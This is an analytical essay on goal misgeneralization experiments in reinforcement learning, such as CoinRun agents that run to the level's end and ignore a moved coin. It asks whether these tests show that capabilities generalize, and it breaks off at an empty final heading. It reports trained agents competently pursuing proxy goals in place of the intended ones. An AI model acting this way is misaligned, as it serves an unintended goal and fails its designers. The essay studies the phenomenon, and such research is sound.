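# Do goal misgeneralization experiments test whether capabilities generalize?

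## The experiments and the claim drawn from them

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which an artificial agent, trained with a correct reward, acts competently in a new setting but pursues something other than the intended goal. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a platform game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end.

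Researchers usually summarize this result by saying that the agent's capabilities generalized but its goal did not. The claim about the goal is easy to accept, but the claim about capabilities needs more care, because the same level generator produced the obstacles and enemies in both the training and test levels, and only the coin's position changed. Do such experiments show that an agent's skills carry over to unfamiliar conditions, or only that the agent can still use those skills on the kind of level where it learned them?

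### Agents, levels and distribution shift

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step an agent receives an observation, chooses an action and sometimes receives a reward, which is a number. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In these experiments it is a neural network that takes in the pixels of the game screen. Training adjusts the network to increase the total reward over an episode (here, one attempt at a level). Nobody writes a goal into the network. If two policies earn the same reward on every training level, the reward gives no basis for preferring either, even if they would behave quite differently elsewhere.

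For a long time researchers tested such agents on the exact game used in training, so a memorized sequence of button presses could be mistaken for skill. Procedural generation avoids this problem by having a program build each level from a random seed, which gives a practically endless supply of levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 procedurally generated games that includes CoinRun. CoinRun's generator chooses the number and types of platform sections, the positions of the crates, the positions and types of the obstacles, and the background and artwork.

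A researcher with a level generator can train an agent on levels from some seeds and test it on levels from others. These held-out levels are new to the agent but come from the same generator, so memorizing the training levels is not enough to pass the test. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents overfitted badly to small training sets and needed as many as 10,000 training levels before their scores on held-out levels caught up with their training scores.

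Still, a held-out level is in-distribution. The training distribution is the range of levels that the generator can produce, with the probability of each, and a held-out level is another draw from it. A distribution shift occurs when the test levels come from a different distribution. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) distinguish these two kinds of test in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, although both are "zero-shot", meaning that the agent gets no practice on the test levels before the researchers score it.

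Kirk and colleagues also classify game environments by what varies between levels, which can be the starting state, the dynamics, the visual appearance or the reward function. In the coin experiments, the reward function never changes, since the coin gives 10 points wherever it lies. "Starting state" covers both the terrain and the coin's position, which matter separately. A more useful description of these tests therefore has the following four factors.

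- Layout: where the walls, platforms, gaps, obstacles and enemies are.
- Dynamics: how the world responds to an action, for example how far a jump carries or what a saw does on contact.
- Visuals: the colours, textures and backgrounds through which the agent sees all this.
- Target position: where the rewarded object is.

Procgen games vary in layout and visuals from level to level. According to the survey's table of environments, their dynamics stay the same, so a jump in CoinRun works the same way on every level.

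### Wrong goals and failed skills

An agent that does badly after a distribution shift may have lost its skill, or it may be using its skill for the wrong end. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) calls the first case capability misgeneralization, in which the policy acts incompetently outside its training distribution. It calls the second goal misgeneralization, in which the policy's behaviour outside that distribution competently advances a high-level goal other than the one its designers intended.

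Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced both failures in one agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order in a three-dimensional world full of obstacles. In training, it learned to follow a partner bot that already visited them correctly. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is capability misgeneralization. They also tested it with a normal view and a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this bot around the obstacles just as ably and incurred penalties, which is goal misgeneralization, even though the reward in training had always been correct.

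The intended goal is the outcome rewarded in training, such as reaching the coin. A proxy goal is a different goal that leads to the same reward in training, such as reaching the right-hand end of the level. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the "intended objective" from the "behavioral objective", which is whatever the agent appears to be optimizing, and they add a formal criterion for comparing a goal-directed explanation of the agent's path with a mechanical one. They also say that capabilities correspond roughly to an understanding of the environment's dynamics, and goals to an understanding of its reward function.

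One reason to distinguish the failures is that they can do different amounts of harm. A stuck agent mostly wastes time. In the sphere world, standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, whereas following the wrong bot led to a heavily negative score. Langosco and colleagues argue more generally that incompetence risks only accidents, while a capable agent with the wrong objective can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

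The remedies differ too, and Ngo and colleagues argue this most clearly. They consider a policy that plans with two learned components. A transition model, p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), predicts the next state from the present state and an action. A reward model, p(r_t | s_t), estimates a state's reward. The policy predicts where various sequences of actions would lead, scores the results with the reward model, and picks the sequence with the best score.

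Ngo and colleagues' example can be adapted to CoinRun. Suppose the agent's reward model gives high scores to the right-hand end of the level instead of the coin. With a poor transition model, the agent misjudges its jumps and falls into a chasm. If the transition model improves, the agent clears the chasm and reaches the wrong place more reliably. The improvement reduces capability misgeneralization but makes goal misgeneralization worse. The real CoinRun agent has no separate planning component, and Ngo and colleagues offer their example as a source of intuition, but in practice too, someone who mistakes one failure for the other may spend effort on a fix that does harm.

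### Four games with a changed target

Langosco and colleagues built their four main experiments by modifying Procgen games. Unless they state otherwise, each agent trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, using a standard algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization. That is ten times the number of levels that Cobbe and colleagues had found sufficient to close the gap between performance on training levels and on held-out levels, so these agents should perform well throughout their training distribution. Langosco and colleagues chose the large number deliberately. They list a diverse training environment among the preconditions of goal misgeneralization, since without it an agent tends to memorize simple action sequences that fail as soon as the environment changes. The tests were zero-shot, meaning that no agent saw the modified test environment during training, except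 in one series of CoinRun runs. The behaviour they report was consistent across several random training seeds.

In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach the coin, which ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In the test, the coin was at a random accessible spot, and the agent generally still went to the end of the level.

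Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, increasing the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. Goal misgeneralization fell steeply when just 2% of the levels had one. In this series, they counted a capability failure when an agent died or got stuck, and so reached neither the coin nor the end of the level, and goal misgeneralization when an agent missed the coin but reached the end. They measured goal misgeneralization on levels with relocated coins but capability failures on the training environments, so their capability figures for CoinRun describe performance under familiar conditions.

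An agent with no interest in the coin will sometimes bump into it, so the paper also calculates an invisible-target baseline, the rate at which an agent that cannot see the coin would hit it by accident. Even the agent trained only with the coin at the end hit it more often than this baseline, so it was perhaps not completely indifferent to coins.

The researchers needed one more test to establish what the agent was pursuing instead of the coin. In training, the end of the level had a wall as well as a coin, so "go to the wall" would have earned the same reward as "go right". The researchers made the wall permeable, and all 114 times the agent reached it, it passed through and kept going right.

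In the ordinary Procgen maze game, a mouse looks for a piece of cheese placed at random. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a version with the cheese always in the upper right corner, then tested it with the cheese placed at random. The agent ignored the cheese and navigated to the corner. They also tried letting the cheese appear anywhere within a small region in that corner during training. Enlarging the region helped, but the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised them, because by then the corner was an imperfect guide to the reward.

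In the maze experiment with a line and a gem, the agent was rewarded during training for reaching a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so no fixed location could serve as a proxy. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent could follow the familiar colour or the familiar shape, but not both. It went for the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes in which the red line blocked the way to the gem). It occasionally got stuck in a corner.

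The researchers acknowledge that whether this counts as goal misgeneralization depends on what the agent was meant to learn. It counts if the agent was meant to collect lines. Such agents do not always prefer colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran the same sort of forced choice on a far larger scale, with more than 100 training histories and 276 pairs of objects in newly generated mazes. Shape tended to matter more than colour in their agents' choices.

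**Keys and Chests** is an adaptation of Heist, another Procgen maze game. The agent is rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce, and an agent that collected every key it could find and opened chests as it came across them did very well. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only display its inventory.

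The proxy goal in this game differs from the others because keys are useful for the intended goal, and the agent seems to have learned to seek them even when they have no further use. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys may have been easier to learn from because they appear more often than the reward. Their evidence is also looser than in CoinRun or the second maze. They describe the hoarding as routine and show that average reward was much lower in the test than in training, but the agent's behavior could still have varied a fair amount from maze to maze.

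### Retained skill and generalized skill

In all four games, the agent moves purposefully but misses what it was trained to get. Saying that it has kept its capabilities could mean two things. The first is that the agent retains the skills it had in training, so it can still handle platforms and saws as well as it did before the coin moved. The second is that its skills generalize out of distribution, so they would still work if the platforms were of an unfamiliar kind, if its jumps covered less distance, or if the game used artwork that the generator never used.

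We can write a CoinRun level as (L, D, V, T), for layout, dynamics, visuals and target position. In training, L, D and V come from some distribution p(L, D, V), while T is always the right-hand end. The test, as Langosco and colleagues describe it, keeps p the same and makes T random. This changes the joint distribution of the four factors, so the test is out of distribution in the ordinary sense, but the factors that decide whether a jump succeeds are distributed as they were in training.

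Let S(p) be the share of levels on which the agent gets to the end alive when L, D and V come from p. The retention claim is that S(p), which measures in-distribution competence, stays roughly the same once T becomes random. This could have turned out false, since a coin in an unusual place might have disrupted the network's behavior. The generalization claim is that the agent also has out-of-distribution capability, meaning that S(p′) is high for some other distribution p′ with different layouts, dynamics or visuals. We can't infer S(p′) from S(p) using the definitions, because an agent could score perfectly on p and still fall into a chasm slightly wider than any in p.

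Langosco and colleagues use both wordings. In their introduction, they describe an agent that pursues the wrong goal "while retaining the capabilities it had on the training distribution", which is exactly the claim about retention. In their abstract, the agent "retains its capabilities out-of-distribution", which could mean either that the agent keeps its old skills when it is out of distribution or that the skills themselves work out of distribution. In their caption to the CoinRun pictures, they describe the agent's capability for solving levels as "generalizing" where its goal does not. These wordings aren't mistakes, because Langosco and colleagues count an agent as out of distribution when any aspect of the environment changes at test time, and moving the coin is enough. They call their test environments "slightly modified". But a reader who takes "out-of-distribution" to describe the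 platforms will misunderstand the claim.

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) takes only a small step from the experiments to the general claim. The paper, which argues for governing groups of AI agents through institutions, treats goal misgeneralization studies as the most direct empirical evidence that goals can emerge spontaneously in trained systems. It describes CoinRun, the cheese maze and Keys and Chests, and says the agents "retain out-of-distribution capabilities yet pursue wrong goals". In the 2022 abstract, "out-of-distribution" described where the agent kept its capabilities, but here it describes the capabilities themselves. A few lines later, the paper concludes that "capabilities generalize while goals do not".

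A definition can also introduce the stronger reading. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) informally describes goal misgeneralization as an agent pursuing a new goal off-distribution "whilst retaining its capabilities", but its formal definition requires the agent to be "robustly capable", with respect to some other objective, on the new distributions. The CoinRun agent plausibly meets this requirement if those distributions differ from training only in the coin's position, but moving the coin doesn't test whether the agent meets it on distributions that include wider chasms or a weaker jump.

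## The case that the tests show only in-distribution competence

A sceptic can accept everything Langosco and colleagues observed and still deny that it shows capabilities generalizing. The objection is based on what the researchers changed between training and testing, and for two of the four games it comes close to a proof.

### What the researchers changed

The table has a separate column for objects, because two of the tests changed which objects appeared or how many there were.

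| Game | Layout | Dynamics | Visuals | Target position | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Same generator | Unchanged | Same artwork | Right-hand end in training, random accessible spot in the test | Unchanged |
| Maze with cheese | Same generator | Unchanged | Same artwork | Upper right corner in training, random spot in the test | Unchanged |
| Maze with line and gem | Same generator | Unchanged | Same artwork for the maze itself | Random in both | Yellow line in training, yellow gem and red line in the test |
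| Keys and Chests | Same generator | Unchanged | Same artwork | Varies in both | Two chests per key in training, two keys per chest in the test |

Only CoinRun and the cheese maze are strictly target-only shifts, in which the target moves but the layouts, dynamics and visuals still come from the training distribution. The line-and-gem maze contains two kinds of object that were absent from the training mazes. Keys and Chests keeps the same objects but reverses their proportions in the test. This also slightly changes what the agent sees, because an agent that hoards keys can collect more of them in its on-screen inventory than its training levels usually allowed.

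Even so, all four tests keep the parts of the game that the agent has to master to get around, except that the follow-up CoinRun test lets the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. That changes the dynamics, but it removes an obstacle, and an agent that keeps moving right needs no skill to cope with the change.

### Why an agent that ignores the target keeps its success rate

Suppose the CoinRun agent ignores the coin, meaning that moving or erasing the coin in an image of the game never changes the probability the policy gives to any action. We can then compare two runs through the same level with the same random draws, one with the coin at the right-hand end and one with it somewhere in the middle.

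1. The opening pictures differ only in the coin, so the policy chooses the same action in both runs.
2. The dynamics are the same and the coin blocks nothing, so the action has the same effect. The next two pictures again differ only in the coin.
3. The same reasoning applies at every later step. The two paths therefore coincide until the agent touches the coin in one of the runs, which ends that episode.
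4. The test draws its layouts, dynamics and visuals from p, as training did. What holds for each level also holds for the average over levels, so paths in the test have the same distribution as paths in training, apart from the episodes that the coin cuts short.

If a policy ignores the target, changing only the target cannot affect how often it succeeds at the proxy goal. We therefore know without running the test that the share of levels on which the agent's path leads to the right-hand end will be S(p), the same as in training.

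Ending the episode when the agent touches the coin does affect the raw counts. Suppose the agent reaches the end of 90 levels out of 100 and dies on the other 10. With coins at random spots, its path happens to run through the coin on 26 of the 90 and, before the fatal mistake, on 4 of the 10. The test then records 30 coins, 64 arrivals at the end without the coin, and 6 deaths. Deaths have fallen from 10 to 6, although the agent plays exactly as it did before. If touching the coin did not end the episode, the counts would again be 90 arrivals and 10 deaths. The invisible-target baseline measures the 30 accidental coins.

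Cobbe and colleagues trained policies with the observations masked out to find what score is trivially achievable in each game. In CoinRun, the blind policy scored 5 points out of 10. The coin gives 10 points and nothing else scores, so the policy must reach the end of about half the levels. Moving the coin would not change that rate. Judged only by whether it performs as well as before, the blind policy would "retain its capabilities" under the shift, although it cannot adjust its play to anything. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained can see, and it reliably reaches the coin in training, but a shift that moves only the coin gives no more information about how far this agent's skill generalizes than about how far the blind policy's does.

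This can be put in terms of evidence. On a broad hypothesis, the agent's skill would survive a weaker jump or new artwork. On a narrow hypothesis, it works only on levels of the kind that the generator produces. Let r be the observation that success at the proxy goal stays the same after the target moves. By Bayes' theorem,

P(broad | r) / P(narrow | r) = [P(r | broad) / P(r | narrow)] × [P(broad) / P(narrow)].

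If an agent ignores the target, r is certain under both hypotheses, apart from sampling error. The first fraction on the right therefore equals 1, and the test doesn't change the odds. Running it on more levels wouldn't change them either.

If the CoinRun agent keeps playing well after the coin is moved, that supports the assumption that its play doesn't depend on where the coin is. A network could instead have learned to treat the coin and the final wall as a single pattern, and played badly when the two were separated. The result shows what the policy responds to, which is why the experiments are convincing about goals, but it adds no evidence that the skill generalizes.

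The usual comparison between goals and capabilities therefore tests goals more severely. During training, "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, and the test separates them by using levels where they call for different behavior. A matching test of skill would take two ways of jumping that worked equally well in training and use levels where only one of them works. For example, an agent might always take off one step before the edge of a chasm, or it might choose its take-off point to suit the chasm's width. Both habits could clear every chasm that the level generator makes, but if the agent's jump were weaker, only the second might succeed. A target-only shift contains no such levels, so it tests the goal where training left it undetermined but tests the skill only where training had already shaped it. Goals would look more fragile than capabilities in such a test even if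 the two generalized equally badly.

Only a looser version of the proof applies to the other two games, because the agents there respond to objects that the researchers changed. Suppose that the agent in the line-and-gem maze responds only to yellow things. It would treat a yellow gem at a random spot like the yellow line of its training mazes and ignore the red line, so it would walk to the gem just as it used to walk to the line. The real agent occasionally got stuck in a corner. The new objects may have disturbed it, or it may sometimes have got stuck in training too.

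In Keys and Chests, the agent may visit objects in a new order, but it still walks between them through the kind of maze it saw in training. The sceptic can interpret this as in-distribution competence but has no proof, because episodes with surplus keys include situations that training rarely or never produced.

### The mouse and the corner

The cheese maze is simple enough to follow square by square. The mouse starts at the bottom left, and the episode ends when it reaches the cheese. Cobbe and colleagues generate the mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which starts with closed rooms and opens walls only between rooms that are not yet connected. It stops when all the rooms are connected, and it never creates a loop. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which studied the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, points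 out that only one shortest path joins any two squares in these mazes.

In a maze of 5 × 5 squares, the algorithm joins nine rooms with eight openings, which makes 17 open squares. Suppose the route from the start to the upper right corner takes eight moves, and the mouse has learned to follow it wherever the cheese is. The cheese can be in any of the 16 open squares other than the start.

- In eight of them, the cheese is off the route. The mouse passes the turning, arrives at the corner and leaves the cheese uneaten, which counts as goal misgeneralization.
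- In seven, the cheese is on the route before the corner. The mouse runs into it and the episode ends, as if the mouse had been looking for it.
- In the last one, the cheese is in the corner, exactly as in training.

The mouse follows the same route in all 16 cases, and only the stopping point varies. It gets the cheese half the time without seeking it, though in larger mazes the route usually covers a smaller share of the squares. Because the mouse can get the cheese by accident, Mini and colleagues restricted their statistics to mazes with a "decision square", where the paths to the cheese and the corner divide.

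Two networks could both head for the corner but find their way differently. One rules out dead ends until a single corridor is left, and the other searches for the shortest path. In a Kruskal maze, which has no loops, they always take the same route because there is only one. In a maze with loops, ruling out dead ends can leave several corridors, and the first network might walk in circles. A handful of mazes with loops could therefore distinguish the two networks, which is impossible in Kruskal mazes wherever the cheese is placed.

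Langosco and colleagues build the same equivalence into a check of whether their formal definition sorts failures correctly. They scripted sample paths on a 20 × 20 grid, designed to match what their maze agents did. Every path starts from a random square and takes the shortest route to a fixed square g. The intended goal is g in the paths that represent ordinary in-distribution behaviour, and some other square in those that represent goal misgeneralization. Both sets of paths therefore have the same distribution.

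The researchers scripted capability failure differently. They kept the intended goal at g and made the paths imitate a policy that can follow only one route, from a fixed start to g. From a random start, this policy moves at random for 50 steps unless it happens to cross that route, which it then follows to the goal. They therefore represented a failure of skill by changing the starting position, on which the skill depends, without moving the target. A capability control likewise shifts layouts, dynamics or visuals while keeping the target and the proxy together.

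A policy can meet the definition without any test of its skill in unfamiliar conditions. It undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the test is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over its paths τ. Here p_agt(τ) is the probability of the path under a mixture of goal-seeking agents, and p_dev(τ) is its probability under a mixture of "devices", policies that map observations to actions without pursuing a goal. An indifferent agent takes the same paths in training and in the test, and the candidate goal "reach the corner" makes those paths equally probable in both. If the paths were clearly goal-directed in training, they will also be goal-directed in the test. Moving the cheese then lowers the reward, which meets the remaining condition.

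### Skill measured on familiar levels

Langosco and colleagues roughly equate capabilities with understanding the dynamics. They describe generalization in reinforcement learning as the problem of achieving high reward despite a shift in "the distribution of observations or the transition dynamics". Their main tests shift only the observations and so leave unchanged the dynamics that, on their account, a capable agent understands.

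Getting through a level also takes perception, so an agent that had mastered jumping could still fail if the artwork were unfamiliar. But the tests didn't change the artwork either.

An agent's success is unsurprising when the mechanics stay the same. Cobbe and colleagues make this point about two other benchmarks, Meta-World and Animal-AI, whose training and test tasks share the same physics. They argue that this makes it plausible to expect generalization even when the details of a task are new. The same could be said of CoinRun with a relocated coin.

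The games come from Procgen, which, according to Langosco and colleagues, exists to study "sample efficiency and generalization to within-distribution tasks". An agent can therefore excel on this benchmark without ever facing an out-of-distribution layout. Defenders of the usual reading can answer that coping with a new level is generalization, even if the level is in-distribution.

Every Procgen game has an easy and a hard setting. Cobbe and colleagues explain that the setting selects a distribution of levels, within which single levels still vary widely in difficulty. Langosco and colleagues could have changed the distribution by training agents on one setting and testing them on the other, but they list only the hard setting among their training parameters.

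Competent play in the Procgen games can be a poor guide to how far a skill generalizes. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, where finishing one level led to the next and any failure ended the episode. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers then put the levels in a random order, performance collapsed, and they concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about levels in general. An agent trained on 100,000 levels is in a far better position, but a larger sample from p only improves the estimate of S(p) and leaves S(p′) unmeasured.

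Even the CoinRun figures for capability failure come from the training environments. Langosco and colleagues plot them alongside those for goal misgeneralization, so a reader could easily assume both describe levels with relocated coins.

An earlier account of the experiments, from 2021, describes a different procedure. The researchers put each trained agent in the test environment, where the coin's position is always random, and reported how often each of the two kinds of failure occurred. The two descriptions cannot both fit the same measurements. The team may have repeated the measurement before publication or corrected the description, and the published version should presumably take precedence.

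The discrepancy matters for the claim that the agents retained their skill. If the researchers counted deaths on levels with relocated coins, their figures directly measure how well the skill held up. If they counted deaths on training levels, the figures are only a baseline, and the evidence for retention is the researchers' general description of what they saw the agents do in the test.

This makes no difference to the claim that skills generalize out of distribution, because on either account the obstacles that killed the agent came from the usual generator. An agent indifferent to the coin would die at nearly the same rate under both procedures, since the only deaths missing from the test would be those the agent avoided by reaching the coin by accident, like the four in the invented example.

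### How much depends on exact indifference

The proof assumes that the target's appearance and position have no effect on the policy's actions, which will seldom be exactly true of a trained network when the target is in plain view. Small effects can add up over an episode. If moving the target changes the probability of any set of actions by at most ε at each step, it changes the probability of reaching the proxy goal by at most Hε over an episode of H steps, leaving aside episodes that the target cuts short. With H = 500 and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 5 percentage points, so the success rate is still nearly fixed in advance. With ε = 0.01, the bound is greater than 1 and guarantees nothing.

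In that case the agent could still fail after the shift, so if its success rate stays high, it has shown some robustness. It can at least handle a coin in an unusual place, although whether it can handle unusual platforms remains unknown. The CoinRun agent is somewhere in this middle ground, since it hit the coin more often than the invisible-target baseline.

The maze networks differ widely. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 of them, placing the cheese at random within the top-right n × n squares, with n from 1 to 15. Mini and colleagues found that the networks for n = 1 and n = 2 did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 region. The derivation should hold well for these two, and n = 1 is the experiment in which the cheese was always in the corner.

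It fails for n = 5. Mini and colleagues ran that network on 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside its training region and the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Whether it did depended partly on distance, with nearby cheese attracting the agent more. A statistical model that used only three distances, two from the decision square to the cheese and one from the cheese to the corner, predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy.

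The researchers also found that, about halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels (grids of numbers that the network computes from the picture) tracked where the cheese was. In 200 mazes, they replaced these channels' values with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

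The setup does not guarantee that the maze agent will succeed at the proxy goal. Mini and colleagues saw it stop short of the corner in one maze, and in some mazes it reached neither the corner nor the cheese. A sceptic can still point out that the mazes came from the same generator used in training. But the agent often reached cheese outside the top-right region, which training never rewarded it for doing, so it is a better candidate for broader skill than a CoinRun agent that keeps moving right, as it did in training.

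## The case that retained competence counts as generalization

When the experiments first appeared in 2021, Rohin Shah, who proposed the term "goal misgeneralization", wrote in his AI alignment newsletter that CoinRun was a particularly clear case in which "the capabilities are robust but the objective is not". His reason was that the agent still avoided obstacles and enemies competently after the coin had moved.

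Nobody could be sure that the agent was indifferent to the coin until the researchers moved it. The sceptic assumes this indifference when replying that the agent was bound to play as well as before.

### Pictures that never occurred in training

Moving the coin produces pictures that the network never received in training. A coin can appear in the middle of a level with no wall beside it, and the end of a level can appear without a coin. An agent that jumps over the coin and carries on will also see it on its left. In *Understanding RL Vision*, a study of the inner workings of a CoinRun network, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) point out that coins never appear in the left half of ordinary CoinRun pictures, because the agent is always in the centre and the coin is always ahead of it.

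In the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained, one network chooses both the route and the jumps. Its convolutional layers, which scan the picture for local patterns, process everything the agent sees. The policy has no separate module for choosing a direction, so an unusual picture could disrupt the agent's jumps as well as its route.

A toy example from Hilton and colleagues shows how this might happen. Suppose a network's estimate of its chance of success should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. In training, a coin and a long wall always appear there together. The network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, and both would fit the training levels equally well. When the coin and the wall appear separately, the second version adds 3 points for the coin and subtracts 1 for the wall. Much larger numbers that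 add up to 2 would also fit the training levels. If the network's tendency to jump depended on the coin and the wall in this way, a coin in the middle of a level could make the agent jump into a saw.

Langosco and colleagues reported no large drop in the agent's ability to survive when the coin was moved. Their experiment therefore did show something about skill, because it found that putting the coin in an unfamiliar place barely affects the actions that keep the agent alive.

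Under the broad hypothesis, the skill would also survive a weaker jump or new artwork. How strongly this result supports that hypothesis depends on how likely a narrowly skilled agent was to be disrupted. Suppose a broadly skilled agent had a 99% chance of playing on without disruption, and a narrowly skilled one had a 70% chance. The result then multiplies the odds in favour of broad skill by 0.99/0.70, or about 1.4, so someone who began at 50% should move to about 59%. If the narrowly skilled agent had a 95% chance, the same person should move only to 51%.

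One of several reasons to prefer the higher figure is an experiment in which Hilton and colleagues edited their network by hand. They found the pattern of internal activity that responded to buzzsaws and changed the weights of the next layer so that it ignored this pattern. In a test on 10,000 levels, failures due to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels. Failures due to left-moving enemies stayed at 0.16%, and no other kind of failure became more common. When they instead edited the original network to ignore left-moving enemies, failures due to those enemies rose from 0.16% to 4.69%, while buzzsaw failures hardly changed. Failures due to right-moving enemies also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%, which may be because enemies can change direction.

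If removing buzzsaws from a network's view has no measurable effect on how it deals with enemies, moving a coin is unlikely to have much effect on how it deals with buzzsaws. This evidence is indirect because Hilton and colleagues studied a deliberately simplified network. It had fewer convolutional layers, which concentrated the features that identify objects in a single layer instead of spreading them over several and mixing them with others. The agents that ignored the relocated coin had a deeper network, which may process different objects less independently.

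Much of a test episode isn't new to the network. CoinRun shows only the part of the level around the agent, so when neither the coin nor the end of the level is in view, the picture could have come from training. These networks have no memory and receive one picture at a time, so they respond to such a picture exactly as they would have in training.

Some test images may also be less new to the network than they look to a person. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* describes a follow-up to the line-and-gem maze, with more than 1,000 agents trained in a simplified version of the game and tested on over 10 million episodes. The agents had learned to detect the target through a single colour channel (red, green or blue). Which channel they used was arbitrary, and retraining with a different random seed could change it. A new object may therefore look much the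 same to such an agent as the old one.

Better evidence for the defenders comes from a change that the researchers may not have intended. The original CoinRun, on which Hilton and colleagues trained their network, paints two small squares in the top left corner of each picture. Their shades give the agent's horizontal and vertical velocity, so a network without memory can tell from a single picture whether the agent is rising or falling. The Procgen version omits them by default, which makes the game "significantly more difficult" according to the documentation of *Procgen Benchmark*, the released code for the games.

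In 2021, the researchers who ran the coin experiments tested this published network in their modified version of Procgen's CoinRun. Like their own agents, the network went to the end of the level and ignored the coin unless it ran into it. Unless the researchers had switched the squares back on, the network was playing without information it had received in every training picture. Jumping plausibly depends on that information, so reaching the end without it would provide a small piece of evidence for out-of-distribution capability, which moving a coin cannot do.

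It is hard to say how strong this evidence is, because the team gave no success rate for levels without the squares. The network failed about 1 level in 200 in its original game. If it failed 1 in 10 without the squares, someone watching a few episodes could still think it was playing as usual.

### The permeable wall

Langosco and colleagues did change the level itself in one test, by letting the agent walk through the wall at the end. They wanted to find out whether the two parts of their agent had learned the same goal.

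Their training algorithm uses an actor, which is the policy that chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates from the same image how much reward is still to come. During training, the critic's estimates help determine which of the actor's choices the algorithm reinforces. During play, the actor doesn't use those estimates, so its choices can conflict with them.

The researchers first gave the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. The researchers also calculated which pixels most influenced the estimate, and found that the end wall influenced it at least as much as the coin did. They concluded that the critic had learned to value the end of the level instead of the coin.

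The permeable wall tested whether the actor shared this preference. If it did, it would stop at the wall, or go through and come back. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked around the 35th time step, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the agent passed through. It did so all 114 times it reached the wall. If the runs were independent, we can be 95% confident that it would do anything else less than 2.6% of the time. Langosco and colleagues call what the actor learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", because the critic had learned to value the wall instead of the coin, and the actor had only learned to move in the wall's direction.

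A defender could argue that this test does show out-of-distribution capability. The agent never went through the end wall in training, yet it still acted coherently there.

However, the test required almost no skill, since a policy that always pressed "right" would also pass through the wall whenever it got there. The 114 cases include only runs in which the agent reached the wall, not those that ended in a chasm on the way. An unfamiliar obstacle just beyond the wall would have tested skill. The result is good evidence about which direction the agent goes, but it adds very little evidence about its competence.

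The critic's behaviour gives the sceptic some support. Training taught the network to predict reward as well as to act. After the coin is moved, the critic wrongly predicts a reward at a bare wall, so its predictions have become worse. Langosco and colleagues treat this as a misgeneralized goal, which fits their rough definition of goals as an understanding of the reward function. But one could also say that the network has lost some of its ability to predict what will happen. Whether it kept all its capabilities therefore depends partly on whether predicting reward counts as one of them.

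### Why the researchers kept everything else the same

The experiments look much stronger as a demonstration that an agent's goal can fail while its skill remains intact. In the conference version of their paper, Langosco and colleagues say they show goal misgeneralization can be a significant issue "even when capability generalization failures are rare". Changing only the target is a sensible way to show this, because we can see where an agent is going only if it stays alive.

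Suppose the researchers had moved the coin and replaced all the artwork at once, and 60 of 100 episodes had ended with the agent falling into a chasm or hitting a saw. The researchers could learn little from those 60 episodes about whether the agent was looking for the coin or the end of the level. In the other 40, an agent that walked past the coin might have been indifferent to it or might not have recognized the new picture of it. Keeping the artwork unchanged makes more of the episodes informative and leaves fewer possible explanations for them. The researchers illustrated capability failure separately by changing the contrast of the agent's pictures, as Langosco and colleagues describe in their conference slides.

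Their claim about goals is also modest. They write that "it is enough to show that a plausible proxy objective exists", and don't try to establish exactly what each agent pursues. One kind of shift can show this if the behaviour isn't a fluke of a single training run, and the conference version reports consistent behaviour across ten random seeds. Sceptics who object that the platforms and saws were too familiar want an experiment with a different purpose.

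This defence works, but it weakens the claim about capabilities. If the experimenters keep the conditions for skill fixed so that the agent will remain competent, its competence can't also be a finding about how well skills generalize. Langosco and colleagues' preconditions fit this reading. They include a training environment diverse enough for the agent to learn "sufficiently robust capabilities", so the researchers assume a robust skill and then test what happens to the goal. Their design can show that an agent's goal may fail while its skill remains intact, but not that skills are generally more robust than goals.

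### Skill on unseen levels

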